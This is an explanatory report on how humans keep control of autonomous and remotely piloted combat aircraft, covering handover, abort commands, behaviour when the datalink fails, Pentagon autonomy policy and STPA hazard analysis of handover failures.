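# Human control of autonomous combat aircraft: handover, abort commands and behaviour when the datalink fails

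## Who controls an autonomous combat aircraft, and through what links

An autonomous combat aircraft is a military aircraft that software can fly for part or all of a mission. In the newest types, the software can also carry out the steps that launch a missile. The US Air Force, which has ordered two such types into production, promises that a human will always make the decision to fire. Whether a human can keep that decision in practice depends on who has authority over what at each moment, the radio links between person and aircraft, and what the aircraft does when those links fail.

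### Three kinds of aircraft

Remotely piloted combat aircraft came before autonomous ones. The MQ-1 Predator and the larger MQ-9 Reaper are each flown by a crew of two in a ground control station, often on another continent. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020), a pilot flies the aircraft and commands the mission, while a sensor operator works the cameras and weapons. A separate crew at an airfield near the fighting handles take-off and landing, and the crew in the United States flies the hours in between. While the radio works, software does only small tasks, such as holding a heading or an airspeed, but it takes over when the radio fails. According to the *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (Bentley, 2022), a Reaper that loses communications flies by itself to a preprogrammed area until its crew regains control. This is a fallback, a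 behaviour that an aircraft adopts by itself when a set condition occurs. Predator and Reaper crews call it the emergency mission.

The uncrewed wingman, a jet that flies alongside crewed fighters, is newer. The Air Force is buying these jets under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. On 16 June 2026 it chose General Atomics to build the FQ-42 and Anduril to build the FQ-44 (Seck, 2026, *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*). Both prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, have since fired a missile, and the Air Force wants at least 500 of the aircraft by 2032 (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). Turkey and Australia have made similar test firings from their own uncrewed jets.

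A CCA's controller gives it high-level directives, which software turns into flying, while a Predator pilot steers the aircraft. An F-22 pilot controlled a YFQ-44A this way in October 2026, according to Stassis (2026) in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. F-22 pilots are in line to be the first airborne controllers, and Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, notes past proposals for three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter. A Predator has two people for one aircraft, but a fighter pilot with eight CCAs would have to manage them all from the cockpit of a ninth aircraft.

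Software also flies some crewed test aircraft. The best known is the X-62A, a modified F-16. In the *ACE* programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI algorithms flew it in 2023 and 2024 in close-range combat manoeuvres against an F-16 with a human pilot. A safety pilot aboard such an aircraft can take control from the software at any moment, without relying on a radio link. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal from X-62A tests about passing control between a human and software, but nothing about what happens when a datalink fails.

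### Two kinds of authority

Air forces have long separated flight control authority from weapon release authority. Flight control authority is the power to command the aircraft's path, speed and attitude at a given moment. Weapon release authority is the power to decide that a crew or an aircraft may fire a particular weapon.

Thompson's *Cleared hot*, an Air Force article on Predator and Reaper strikes, describes how a strike is approved and carried out. The crew finds a possible target and tells a joint terminal attack controller, a specialist who directs air attacks for troops on the ground. The controller takes it to the ground force commander, who checks the likely collateral damage with a targeting specialist and the legal position with a military lawyer, then seeks approval from the first one-star general in the chain of command. The controller gives the crew an attack briefing and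 clearance only after that approval. The pilot then squeezes the trigger, and the sensor operator holds a laser on the target for the missile to follow. The process takes from a few minutes to several hours. Throughout, the pilot has flight control authority but cannot approve the strike alone, and the general who approves it has no control over the aircraft's flight.

An abort is a command that stops an action under way, and Thompson describes two kinds. Before release, the controller calls the abort and the crew keeps the weapon on the rail. After release, the sensor operator moves the laser spot to a place where the missile will do no harm. The second kind requires a weapon that follows a spot a person can move, and a radio link that works in both directions, since the operator has to see the scene and steer the laser. Other abort commands stop different things. A pilot may abort a software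 controller and fly on by hand, or a range safety officer may abort a whole flight.

Uncrewed wingmen that can run a launch sequence shift part of the work of firing a weapon from the human to software. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that CCAs can carry out the weapon employment sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are compatible, since a human decides that a shot will happen and software works through the steps, but how much the human decides depends on the parameters. A pilot who limits them to one identified aircraft and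 the next thirty seconds has decided on a particular shot, while one who allows anything hostile inside a large area for the next half hour has made a much vaguer decision and left software to fill in the rest. The announcement puts no limit on how wide the parameters may be.

### One sortie from patrol to return

Suppose an F-22 pilot leads an uncrewed wingman on patrol near a border. Pilots have already rehearsed something close to this. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes an F-22 sending an MQ-20 orders to fly a combat air patrol, change waypoints, manoeuvre and carry out simulated engagements. The MQ-20 is an uncrewed jet that stands in for collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) in tests.

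On patrol, the pilot chooses the area and height, then mostly watches while software flies the wingman's circuits. When the wingman's radar detects an unknown aircraft and software classifies it as probably hostile, the pilot's display shows a proposal to turn towards it for a better look. Depending on the design, the wingman may wait for the pilot's approval, or it may turn unless the pilot refuses within a few seconds. The wingman then locks on, concentrating its radar on the target to get a track good enough for a missile. A designer could require the pilot's approval for lock-on or treat it as routine sensor work. Under the Air Force's stated policy, the pilot must decide whether to fire. Software then chooses the moment to release the missile, and an abort can still stop the release in the seconds after the pilot's order. Afterwards, software flies the wingman home and somebody at the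 airfield takes charge of the landing.

The human's role can take four forms, and it can change several times in one flight. A human who *decides* must order a step before it happens. A human who *approves* must agree to a step that software proposes before it goes ahead. A human with a *veto* can stop a step, but it goes ahead unless they do so in time. A human who only *watches* sees the step on a screen and has no means, or no time, to change it.

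Approval and veto can look almost identical in a cockpit, with the same box on the display and the same button. If the radio fails and the wingman receives no message, it does not shoot if it needs approval, but it does if it is subject only to a veto.

Approval is only as reliable as the pilot's understanding of what the display shows. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said on 1 December 2026 that cognitive load was already overwhelming operators and that the service risks "drowning people in the data" once it connects everything, Trevithick reports. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the fighter portfolio, has said that pilots at first wanted all the information and control over every detail of what the CCA did. As they grew comfortable, Seck quotes him as saying, their attitude became "Nah, I don't need to see that." Helfrich presents this as a sign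 of growing trust, and it may be one, but it is an official's anecdote about his own programme, with no measurements to support it. When pilots stop looking at a type of information, they are no longer approving what the aircraft does with it but only watching, whatever the rules call their role.

### Command link, return link and silence

A command link carries a remote human's orders to the aircraft, and a return link carries the aircraft's data and pictures back. Both are radio links, and either can run directly between two antennas in line of sight or through a satellite.

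Line-of-sight radio is fast but has a short range. An old military document on the Predator, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives the range of its line-of-sight link as about 100 nautical miles (185 km). Hills and the curve of the Earth block the signal, and an aircraft at 10,000 feet drops below a ground antenna's radio horizon at roughly 120 nautical miles. Beyond that, the crew needs a satellite link. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* into a Predator that vanished over Afghanistan in July 2011 describes the usual routine. A launch crew uses line-of-sight radio to fly the aircraft up to height and check its systems. It then transfers control, coordinating by internet chat or telephone, to a crew in the United States using a satellite link, and takes the aircraft back for landing. Any such transfer of control is a handover, whether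 between two humans or stations or between a human and software, in either direction. Handovers are frequent. On that flight, the first came seven minutes after take-off, and the crew on duty when the link failed, some nineteen hours in, was the fifth to fly the aircraft.

Satellite links add delay. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 km up, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to go up and back down, plus time for encoding, encryption and ground networks. Wikipedia's *General Atomics MQ-9 Reaper* gives a total of 1.2 seconds for a command to reach a Reaper, which is a rough figure from a weak source but not implausible. At its cruising speed of about 230 miles an hour, the Reaper travels some 120 metres in that time, and the pilot was already reacting to an old picture when the command was sent. This delay is tolerable for circling an area but bad for landing, which is one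 reason the airfield keeps its own crew. Satellites in low orbit cut the signal's travel time to a few thousandths of a second each way. In May 2026 General Atomics announced that an F-35 had controlled an MQ-20 over a low-orbit satellite link.

Either link can fail without the other. Losing only the return link is worse for the crew than losing only the command link, because their screens freeze while their controls still work. In March 2016 a Predator crew who had lost only the return link believed that both links were down and that the aircraft was flying its emergency mission. But the aircraft was still responding to their throttle, which was set to idle, and it descended until it hit the ground. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) calls this being "commanded in the blind".

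Designers usually define link loss as the failure of the command link, the return link or both for longer than a set time. A short time limit sends the aircraft into its fallback whenever a steep turn puts a wing between the antenna and the satellite, but a long one leaves the aircraft carrying out old orders with nobody able to stop it.

The timer measures only how long the link has been silent, so it cannot identify the cause. Jamming overwhelms a receiver with noise, and from inside the aircraft it can look just like a fault. A sudden rise in noise at the aircraft's own receiver hints at jamming, but a failing receiver or a friendly transmitter can cause the same rise. If the jammer targets the satellite instead, the aircraft may simply stop receiving messages, as it would if a cable were unplugged in the ground station. Jamming of the return link affects the receiver at the far end, where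 nothing on the aircraft can detect it. Even investigators with months to work may not find the cause. A Predator disappeared in September 2017 after it lost its satellite link, and the Air Force attributed the failure to re-establish the link to "unknown reasons", according to Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019).

The same fallback therefore has to cover both jamming and equipment failure. If the aircraft returns to base whenever the link drops, an enemy can force it back by jamming the link, but if it continues an attack, a broken antenna is enough to prevent a human from aborting it.

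### Escalation short of firing

Escalation means a step up in the use or threat of force. Firing is the last step, and locking on with radar is an earlier one. Many aircraft carry a receiver that warns the crew when a radar has fixed on them, and the crew then has to assume that a missile could follow within seconds. Modern radars can often track a target while still sweeping the sky, so the warning is less clear than it once was. Crossing a border or the edge of an exclusion zone is also an escalation, as is aggressive manoeuvring. In March 2023, by the American account, a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an MQ-9 over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in the water, although no shots had been fired.

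The U.S. Air Force's promise of human control over CCAs is firmest on weapon release. A CCA could lock on to a foreign fighter or cut across its nose without breaking that part of the promise. The Air Force announcement also says that the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times", which might cover such acts, but it does not say whether a pilot must approve each one beforehand or can only call the aircraft off.

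Engineers tend to hand defensive manoeuvres to software sooner than attacks. The first argument for this is that a remote pilot has little time to respond. A missile flying at one kilometre a second covers its last ten kilometres in ten seconds. If the warning takes 1.2 seconds to reach the pilot and the command takes 1.2 seconds to return, link delay takes up about a quarter of that time. Mistakes are also less serious, since a needless turn wastes fuel and perhaps spoils the aircraft's position, while a needless missile launch may kill people and start a war. Dodging also requires much less knowledge. The software only needs to detect that something is approaching fast, whereas before an attack somebody must establish what the target is and whether the rules allow firing on it.

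This is a good argument for a narrow set of manoeuvres, but it gets weaker as more actions are counted as defensive. A hard turn away from a missile can carry an aircraft over a border, or point its antenna away from the satellite just when the pilot most wants to intervene. Shooting at whoever launched the missile is an attack, even if it is classed as defence, and the argument that defensive actions do little harm no longer applies.

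### What the evidence can show

Written rules show what a government requires and whom it holds responsible, but an aircraft can still fail to comply. Hazard analysis, in which engineers work through the ways a command can be lost, arrive late or reach the wrong station, can find a fault before anyone builds the system, but it gives little idea of how often the fault will occur. A mathematical proof covers every case in its model, but not cases the model leaves out. Simulators allow researchers to repeat one handover many times with real people, though the participants know that no lives are at risk. Flight tests use real sensors in real air, but there are few of them and they take place in friendly airspace. Having a safety pilot aboard also removes the dependence on radio that matters most for uncrewed aircraft. Accident reports come from service use, where links fail at bad moments and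 crews are tired. Because they leave out link losses that ended with a normal landing, they can show how a fallback fails but not how often.

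## Written rules and safety standards

The main American rule on armed autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023. The 2023 text was in force in June 2026, when the Air Force ordered its two CCA types into production. Shortly before that, on 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, in which he gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered it to review the policy every year. The Pentagon can drop any 2023 requirement from a later edition, as it did in 2023 with the 2012 edition's rule on lost communications.

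### Who selects the target

The directive requires designers to build weapons that leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon does not define "appropriate". The human must be able to exercise judgment at some point, but not necessarily at the moment of firing. A commander who approves a mission hours before take-off may satisfy the wording.

Pentagon policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each shot, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary published before the 2023 rewrite. Many people nonetheless believe the policy requires one. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the rewrite, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. The Air Force's promise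 that a human will decide on every CCA shot therefore goes further than the directive, and the service could withdraw it without any change to the directive.

The Pentagon's directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, rank them and choose when to fire. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific target group, but a model of aircraft does not.

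This limits the "pilot-defined parameters" within which the Air Force says a CCA can run its launch sequence. If the pilot selects one aircraft, or one flight of four, and software carries out the steps of the shot, the CCA is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the pilot tells it to shoot any fighter of a certain type inside a box of airspace, it is acting as an autonomous one. The Pentagon can still permit the second arrangement, but only after a more demanding review. The distinction can also become unclear in flight, for example when a group of four splits up and two other aircraft join one of the halves. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) regards the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

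### Senior review and the ways around it

Three senior officials must review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before it is fielded. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

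The reviewers check that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get more input from its operator before continuing. Before the weapon is fielded, they also look for test results under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and for clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions or intended targets triggers a new review.

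Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these requirements, and officials need only document why a weapon belongs in that class. Weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided that an operator supervises them and they engage only materiel (equipment). In 2023 the Pentagon added an exemption for supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. A wingman that shot down incoming missiles by itself would seem to qualify. It is less clear whether the exemption would also cover shooting at the fighter that launched them, because a fighter is equipment with a person inside.

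The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is hard to reconcile with link loss. It covers only operator-supervised weapons, which the directive defines as those whose operators can step in and stop an engagement, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". The Pentagon lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Read literally, the definition excludes any wingman that can be stopped only by radio, because a jammer would remove the operator's supervision. A programme office could reply that the definition concerns how the weapon is designed, and that an abort which works in most failures is enough. The directive contains no worked example that settles the question.

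The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need" if any one of the officials who conduct it requests a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has been active in using armed drones.

### The missing rule on lost communications

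The 2012 edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the system would not select and engage targets by itself that no operator had previously selected. If a crew had selected a radar site before the jamming began, the aircraft could still attack it.

Horowitz described the 2023 changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the new text seemed designed to make it easier to bring autonomous weapons into the arsenal. On link loss, Horowitz's description is mostly fair. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if its makers intend none of its modes to operate autonomously. A fallback mode that searched for new targets after the datalink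 failed would be autonomous, so the aircraft would need the full review.

But the old rule specified what the aircraft must not do, while the new test depends on what its makers intend. The new test therefore does not cover a software fault that unintentionally picks a new target during jamming. The 2023 directive covers such a fault only through a general duty to minimise the "probability and consequences of failures". The Pentagon explains that this does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets", so a designer cannot assume that the Pentagon always wants the aircraft to hold fire.

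The requirement to stop or ask the operator helps a little. Asking requires both links, so an aircraft that has lost either one must stop. But the requirement applies only when the aircraft cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended. If the commander allowed two hours, an aircraft that loses a link after five minutes may have almost two hours left to attack.

### The 2021 safety precepts

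The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) contains 36 numbered precepts for the people who manage, operate and design unmanned systems. All are recommendations, worded with "should". A programme that departs from one is supposed to record its engineering reasons, and the official who accepts the risk is supposed to review them.

The guide defines a "command entity" as a human with the authority to command the system. That person can authorise a "control entity" to carry out commands, and can rescind or transfer the authorisation. A control entity may be a human or software, and it too can authorise another control entity, rescind that authorisation or transfer it "at any time". An F-22 pilot could therefore hand control to one program, which could hand it to another, and only the command entity would have to be human. To protect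 that person's authority, the department recommends that no unmanned system allow "subversion of an authorized human command or control".

A commander who withdraws an authorisation in flight still has to get a message to the aircraft. If the command link is dead, the withdrawal changes who is entitled to control the aircraft, but the aircraft cannot receive the message.

The precept for handovers is that one operator should keep "positive and active control" throughout. This rules out a gap between the old station giving up control and the new one taking it. Because the guide reserves the word "operator" for humans, the precept also suggests that a pilot who hands over to software should stay in control until the transfer is complete. It does not specify how either side confirms that the transfer is complete, or who controls the aircraft if the link fails halfway. A related design precept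 is that the aircraft should obey valid commands only from its control entity, which requires the aircraft to have an up-to-date record of which entity that is.

Under the precepts, designers should give every system an abort function that moves it to a safe state. But operators should be able to abort the mission only "if appropriate and feasible", and to take control on much the same terms. An operator may therefore not always be able to trigger the abort function, most obviously when the datalink fails.

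The department recommends arming weapons as late as possible. It allows firing if either a human consents to the shot or the control entity consents under criteria that the operator set or checked beforehand. Since the control entity may be software, a weapon could be launched without a human decision on that particular shot. Another precept limits autonomy to targets that "have been predefined by an authorized human". Under that wording, an operator could predefine a model of aircraft, which the directive does not accept as a specific target group.

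The guide also recommends "deterministic checkpoints", where the control entity reviews what the software plans to do next. The control entity must approve the plan in a semi-autonomous system, while in a supervised autonomous one it can intervene but its approval is not required. This difference matters most when there is no radio contact. If the control entity is itself software, the human may only be able to watch.

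None of the 36 precepts mentions link loss by name, although loss of control and loss of communications come first in the guide's list of safety concerns. The closest is a recommendation that the system move to a preset safe state after a "safety significant failure". The department defines a safe state as one with an acceptable level of risk for the current mode and surroundings. In its example, armed weapons are unsafe in storage but safe during an attack.

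A wingman might lose its link three seconds after the pilot consents to a shot. If a friendly aircraft has just crossed the line of fire, the safe state is disarmed. If the target is about to fire on the pilot's own F-22, a designer could defend staying armed. The software has to choose without further input from the pilot, and the precepts leave each programme to decide how it should do so.

The advice to operators is clearer. They should treat the system as unsafe until they can verify otherwise. The Predator crew of March 2016 did the opposite when they assumed that the emergency mission had begun. But they had no working return link, so even if they had followed the advice, they would have had little means of verifying anything.

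### Two industry and alliance standards

The engineering standards body SAE International covers weapons in *Considerations for Safe Store Operation on Manned and Unmanned Vehicles* (AIR6027A, 2017). A store is anything an aircraft carries and can release, such as a missile or a fuel tank. The document describes how designers might apply to unmanned aircraft the safety principles that American and European authorities had accepted for weapons on crewed ones. SAE first issued it in 2012 as guidance, not a complete safety programme.

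Experience with crewed aircraft is a sensible starting point for safety standards, since a missile can fail to leave its rail or ignite by accident whether or not anyone is in the cockpit. That experience is less useful for control of the weapon, because a fighter pilot's arming switch connects to the weapon through the aircraft's wiring, while a remote pilot's switch depends on a radio link that an enemy can attack.

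NATO's STANAG 4586 sets a standard interface between unmanned aircraft and control stations, so that one country's station can work with another's aircraft. It divides control into five levels. A station only receives the aircraft's data at levels 1 and 2, indirectly at the first and directly at the second. Level 3 adds control of the payload, such as a camera, level 4 adds control of the flight except for take-off and landing, and level 5 includes those as well. A handover can therefore transfer only some of an aircraft's functions, with one station steering the camera while another flies the aircraft. The levels describe what a station can technically command but do not determine who has authority to release weapons.

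### Hold fire or carry on

None of these documents resolves the hardest question about link loss, which is whether the aircraft should hold fire or carry on with its attack. Holding fire lets an enemy stop the attack by jamming the link, but carrying on means relying on an earlier approval when the situation may have changed.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for more autonomy in *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. They call the datalink the critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts it, they write, most such machines turn into "scrap that falls out of the sky or drifts off course". They want machines that can take a goal, find the target and choose how to strike it. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy site, makes a similar argument about a war in the Indo-Pacific, where American forces may have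 to fight without reliable communications. It argues that the human who matters is the one who authorises force before anyone deploys the weapon.

Bondar and Mande draw mainly on Ukraine, where by their figures drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. The war there is good evidence that radio links are a weakness in modern war, but weaker evidence about what a CCA should do. Many of the drones in Ukraine are cheap and expendable, while a CCA flies with a crewed fighter. That fighter may be only a few kilometres away, and short links are generally harder to jam than long ones. Bondar and Mande are also inconsistent about how far the technology has come. They write in one place that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", and in another that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems".

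In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017), Hall, then an autonomy analyst for the Joint Staff, expected degraded communications to create a need for more autonomy. But he also warned that machines can be spoofed and deceived in ways that humans can't, because they lack the common sense to notice when data look wrong. He wanted safeguards against firing too early, killing friendly troops and escalating by accident.

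This matters a great deal for link loss because the enemy chooses when to jam and can prepare what the aircraft will see next, for example by putting a decoy where the target used to be. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Marine Corps veteran, raised a related fear in a letter to the defense secretary about the rewrite of the directive. He warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger incidents, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in a host country after a strike on civilians or allied troops. Gallego was not writing about link loss in particular, but it is an obvious opportunity for that kind of manipulation.

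To address the safety worry, Bondar and Mande want the military to start experimenting in its own exercises, study where the software fails and expand its autonomy step by step. They add that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They are right that caution carries risks, since an aircraft that holds fire may let an enemy bomber through. But exercises are least helpful with the problem Hall raised, that operators find it hard to predict how a system will behave against an enemy who adapts.

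The 2012 directive allowed the aircraft to attack targets that a human had selected before the link failed. Air forces already accept this for short periods with homing missiles, which may fly on under an approval that nobody can update once the pilot has fired and turned away. The 2023 directive classes such weapons as semi-autonomous if crews use them in ways that make the seeker likely to find only the selected target.

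An approval to attack can become outdated within minutes. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 15 kilometres in a minute. If an autonomous wingman loses track of its target for a few minutes and then detects a similar aircraft, its software must decide whether it is the same one. The Pentagon defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, so that decision looks very much like a new selection made by software. Even if the target is a building, people can enter it after the strike is approved, and without a datalink no crew can steer the missile away.

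The best default is probably for approval of an attack to expire after a time the pilot sets, short for a moving target and longer for a fixed one, or immediately if the aircraft loses track of the target. An enemy could still prevent an attack by jamming the datalink before the pilot approved it, but jamming afterwards would not be enough to stop it. The directive and the precepts both allow this approach but do not require it.

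### Congress and the United Nations

Congress may turn some of this policy into law. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described draft rules in the Senate and a more limited House version, which would require the Pentagon to update its directive but leave it more discretion. It was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate rules. If it did, the Pentagon could no longer remove them simply by reissuing the directive.

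Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members gave a group of government experts until the treaty's review conference in late 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text, and any treaty that resulted would bind only the countries that ratified it. By March 2026, a growing number of states and campaign groups were calling for regulation or a ban on ethical grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

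### From the rule to the aircraft

The existence of a rule doesn't show that any particular aircraft complies with it, and the Pentagon publishes little that would help an outsider check. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. Much of the wording would also be hard to test. An engineer can't measure whether a level of human judgment is "appropriate" in the way they can measure whether an abort command takes effect within half a second.

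The Pentagon partly recognises this. Its 2023 directive calls for "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of a weapon that does not use AI. For the AI parts, it calls for testable requirements that implement the Pentagon's ethical principles, one of which is that people can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. With a CCA, that principle must also hold when the datalink is down. To test this, someone has to jam the link after a pilot has approved a shot and check whether the aircraft holds fire.

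## Hazard analysis: how handover and abort commands can go wrong on paper

Before engineers can test how an aircraft responds to a jammed datalink, they have to identify and record that failure, which they do through hazard analysis. Older methods mostly start from parts that break, so they can miss accidents in which every part works as designed, such as when the pilot and the software each leave the flying to the other. Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands instead. It treats accidents as failures of control and covers humans and software in the same way.

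### STPA in four steps

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) sets out the method. Analysts begin with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a wrecked aircraft or a failed mission. They then list hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Flying too close to another aircraft is a hazard, whereas a brake failure is only a possible cause of one. Analysts then restate each hazard as a safety constraint, such as a requirement that the aircraft keep a minimum distance from others.

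Next, the analysts draw a control diagram. They place each controller above whatever it controls, so that height on the page shows authority, and draw arrows down for commands and up for feedback. Each controller also has an understanding of the situation, which may be wrong. A downward arrow shows that a command has a route, but the command may not arrive or be obeyed. For a remotely piloted aircraft, one arrow may stand for a button, an encoder, a network switch, a transmitter, a satellite and a receiver. Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose mistakes, such as two people being able to send conflicting orders to the same machine.

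The third step is to take each command and look for situations in which it would be unsafe. There are four ways this can happen, shown here for an order to abort an attack:

- Nobody gives the command when it is needed. The pilot does not notice that the target is an airliner.
- Somebody gives it when it does harm. The pilot calls off a shot at a fighter that is about to fire on the pilot's own aircraft.
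- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The missile has already left.
- It lasts too long or stops too soon. The wingman holds fire only while the pilot presses the button, and the pilot lets go.

The last of these applies only to continuous commands, since a single button press has no duration. Analysts must list an unsafe command even if a backup exists, because they assume the backup fails too. Timing may be the hardest part to get right when a human supervises software. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies the method to AI systems in general, singles out timing and duration because humans and AI can work at very different speeds.

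Finally, the analysts write scenarios that explain how each unsafe command could come about. They also have to explain how a correct command could fail to take effect, which matters as much as a bad decision for an aircraft on a radio link. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also includes such failures among the routes to disaster.

*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) gives an example in which no component breaks but the abort is itself the unsafe command. An uncrewed jet is landing by itself, and its software aborts the landing when there is too little fuel for another attempt. The software has no measurement of the crosswind at the runway, so it estimates the crosswind from how much the aircraft slips sideways at altitude, and the estimate is too high. The remote operator has a report from the ground that the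 wind is fine and expects a landing. The operator asks for the landing again, the software aborts again, and fuel runs down before the operator overrides it.

### Have Leash, a flight test on paper

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), by Hobbs and Heiner of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues, applies STPA to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. In the test, a neural network flies a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A separate monitor, called a run-time assurance system, changes unsafe commands before they reach the aircraft, to prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside a boundary on the map. The wingman is either the X-62A or a modified Learjet, with a safety pilot and a test engineer aboard.

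Four of the five losses on their list are injury or death, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft and failure of the mission. The fifth is the consequences of entering prohibited airspace. They note that in operations this "might signal unintended aggression" and provoke a response from another country. They list communication dropouts and loss of GPS among the things that could take an aircraft out of its permitted airspace, so link loss is an escalation risk as well as a control problem.

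The control diagram has the ground station at the top, the lead aircraft in the middle and the wingman at the bottom. The lead aircraft is above the wingman because its pilot would command the wingman in service. The test conductor in the ground station runs the mission, watches data from the aircraft and talks to the pilots by radio. The test conductor, the lead pilot and the wingman's safety pilot can each stop the test at any time if they think it unsafe. But the safety pilot has the final say on safety of flight, partly because the lead pilot may not always be able to see the wingman.

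Mission orders thus come from higher in the chain of command, while the pilot has the final say on safety. This arrangement works well when there is a pilot on board. A CCA has none, so the final say has to go to someone farther away, who sees less of what is happening around the aircraft, or to software.

At every test point, a short planned exercise, control passes from the safety pilot to the network and back. Human pilots take off and fly both aircraft to the range. The control room chooses a test point, and the wingman's test engineer selects it and activates the network and its monitor together. When the exercise ends, the engineer deactivates both, and the safety pilot flies the wingman until the next test point.

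Inside the wingman, a control selector receives commands from the software and from the safety pilot in parallel and passes one set to the aircraft. A separate trip unit switches the selector to the pilot's commands if the aircraft exceeds a preset limit, for example on speed or roll rate, or if the pilot asks for control. The table gives the main failures that Hobbs and colleagues list for these exchanges.

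| Stage | What goes wrong | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | The crew turns the monitor back on when the wingman is already too close to the lead or outside the boundary | Somebody turned the monitor off in flight | The cockpit interface checks for this and alerts the crew first |
| Activation | The wingman gets no formation position to fly to | The lead did not send it, or data dropped out | The wingman reports the gap and follows a contingency plan |
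| Automatic deactivation | The trip unit switches to the pilot for no good reason | Noisy data close to a limit | Training keeps the network within limits despite noise |
| Takeover | The pilot acts too late | Distraction, or losing sight of the lead | The pilot ends the test if either lasts too long |
| Takeover | The pilot acts too early | Poor knowledge of the safety limits | The team covers the limits in every briefing |
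| Takeover | The pilot's flight commands do not reach the selector | A transmission fault | The signal probably needs two to four separate paths |
| Takeover | The trip unit does not switch when the pilot asks | A fault in the unit | The pilot gets a warning, and the unit defaults to pilot control |
| After a switch | The crew sees the wrong status, or none | A reporting or display error | The crew corrects the error or follows a contingency plan |
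| Lost communications | The wingman stops receiving the lead's position at close range | A system error or data dropout | The wingman alerts the lead and operator, then holds its path, circles, returns to base or flies to a distant point |

The wrong-status failure is easy to overlook. If the trip unit has switched control to the pilot but the display still shows the software in control, the pilot may not know that they need to fly the aircraft.

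The pilot's request for control also passes through the trip unit, so one fault could disable both the automatic trip and the pilot's switch. Defaulting to pilot control is the right response to a fault the unit detects, but it does not help if the unit freezes with the software in control and detects no fault.

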